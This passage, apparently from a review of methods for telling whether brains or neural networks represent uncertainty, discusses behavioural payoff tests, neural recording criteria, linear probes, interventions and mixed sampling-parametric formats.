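| MAP estimate | 1 | 10 |

The first payoff separates the MAP estimate from the others but can't separate the bell curve from the exact posterior. The second payoff separates those two. The average answer under either payoff can't separate samples from the exact posterior, so the researcher has to repeat the question and see whether the answers vary as samples would.

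Some popular experiments don't meet the criterion. People combine a visual cue and a sound cue about as well as Bayes' rule prescribes, but a system that minimises a penalty for disagreeing with each cue would do the same without any probabilities. Lippl and colleagues therefore don't accept MAP estimation or cue combination as tests, even if the subject transfers them to a new task. They also reject an experiment that used bell curves and squared error, because the best answer in that case is also the MAP estimate.

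They also exclude systems whose uncertainty never varies independently of the estimate. If a system always assumes an error of 10%, a later stage could supply that number, and testing the system with new payoffs would not show whether its representation included it.

The evidence is partial. One study found that the variability of V1 neurons' responses in macaques reflects uncertainty from several kinds of visual noise, but it didn't measure behaviour. Louise Whiteley and Maneesh Sahani found in 2008 that people came close to the best strategy when two answers earned different rewards, even without immediate feedback. Neither study tested both criteria.

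### What recordings can establish

Walker and colleagues suggest four criteria for experiments that record from neurons. They can be illustrated with neurons that might represent uncertainty about orientation.

| Criterion | What the experimenter checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Activity changes as uncertainty changes | The neurons may represent contrast, which affects uncertainty |
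| Specificity | Activity still follows uncertainty at a fixed contrast | The neurons may represent another cause of uncertainty, or attention |
| Invariance | Activity stays the same if only the cause of the uncertainty changes | The neurons may reflect a general state of being unsure |
| Functionality | Changes in activity go with changes in behaviour | A third process may influence both |

Edgar Walker and James Cotton's team predicted monkeys' choices from V1 activity, which is strong evidence of functionality, and they also held the contrast fixed. But Lippl and colleagues object that the neurons could have represented the monkey's own estimate of the contrast, which may vary even when the real contrast doesn't. A later brain area could then have worked out the uncertainty from that estimate.

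How much evidence each criterion provides also depends on the kind of study. Some researchers estimate uncertainty from the stimulus or the subject's behaviour and look for matching neural activity. Others assume a particular code and calculate the uncertainty from the activity. The second approach guarantees sensitivity, so the evidence has to come from behaviour or the stimulus. Walker and colleagues found that studies assuming a probabilistic population code tested the link with behaviour more often than those assuming samples, and they knew of no study that calculated uncertainty from an assumed code and also tested invariance. The stronger behavioural evidence for population codes may therefore partly reflect which experiments people have run. None of the four criteria identifies the format, which requires comparing several codes on the same recordings, as Ujfalussy and Orbán did for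 place cells.

### Linear probes and interventions

With the controls described earlier, a linear probe can show that a system's internal state contains more than a point estimate. The readout fallacy is still a risk, because the probe may reconstruct the posterior from a stored copy of the evidence.

Averaging a system's memory over many runs can also make single samples look like an exact posterior. For example, a robot that draws one sample after a "door" reading stores cell 2 in 40% of runs and cell 8 in 26.7%, so the average reproduces the exact posterior although no single run contained it. In an ordinary artificial network, a researcher can easily check for random sampling by repeating the same input. If the activations are identical each time, they can't contain fresh random samples, though they could still contain a fixed set of particles.

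Interventions can show whether a system uses information about uncertainty. Even a quantity that engineers designed as a distribution may have a different function. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a mean and a standard deviation for each of several hidden numbers, then draws those numbers at random and reconstructs the input from them. Researchers replaced the random draws with other ways of keeping the network's output smooth and got comparable performance. Lippl and colleagues conclude that the distribution in such a network is arguably not a probabilistic representation.

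An intervention can also distinguish formats if its effect means something different in each. Haefner and colleagues propose cooling a brain area so that its neurons fall silent. In a sampling code, this silence means that the area's variable is certainly zero, whereas in a probabilistic population code it means that the area has no information. In the robot and trolley example, if one position becomes certain, the variance of the other falls from 1 to 0.19, so a sampling code predicts less variable activity in connected areas. If information about one position disappears, the other may become less certain, so a population code predicts less activity on average. The experiment assumes that the rest of the brain interprets silence in the way each code implies.

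More precise interventions could test which patterns of activity affect later areas. If several neurons represent one sampled value by their average, raising the activity of some and lowering that of others by the same total should have no effect on later areas. In a parametric code, only changes that alter the distribution's parameters should have an effect.

### Mixed formats

A system may combine samples and parameters, for example by sampling the parameters of a simple distribution instead of sampling the hidden variable. After two "door" readings, the corridor robot might hold a narrow bell curve around cell 2 at most moments and one around cell 8 at the others. A researcher who examined a single moment would find a parametric summary with one peak, and would see the jumps between two places, as with samples, only by recording for longer. Averaged over time, the curves form a mixture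 that can represent both peaks with fewer draws than single points would need.

Haefner and colleagues describe work that places variational inference and sampling at opposite ends of a range of methods. The brain may use a method somewhere in between. Shivkumar and colleagues suggest that their model might also be a mixture of distributions with sampled parameters.

The format can also depend on the timescale. A neuron that samples whether a feature is present either fires or stays silent at each moment, but its firing rate over a second approximates the feature's probability. More generally, averaging a sampling code over time can produce a distributed distributional code. Different groups of neurons may use different formats, as in the earlier suggestion that the brain combines two kinds of population code.

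Other proposals don't fit neatly into any of the four representations. Will Dabney and colleagues suggested in 2020 that neurons could represent a distribution of rewards through expectiles, which are averages that give different weights to rewards above and below them. Suppose a reward is 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Three neurons that weight rewards above their own value one third, one and three times as heavily as rewards below it would settle at 1.8, 4 and 6.7. If the reward were always 4, all three would settle at 4. The spread of the neurons' values therefore reflects the uncertainty, without a fixed family of distributions or random draws.

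The brain may also have no general format for representing uncertainty. Haefner and colleagues allow that it may have learned to handle probabilities differently for different tasks and variables. A monkey's neurons could then pass every test for a population code when the monkey judges orientation but fail the same tests when it judges motion.
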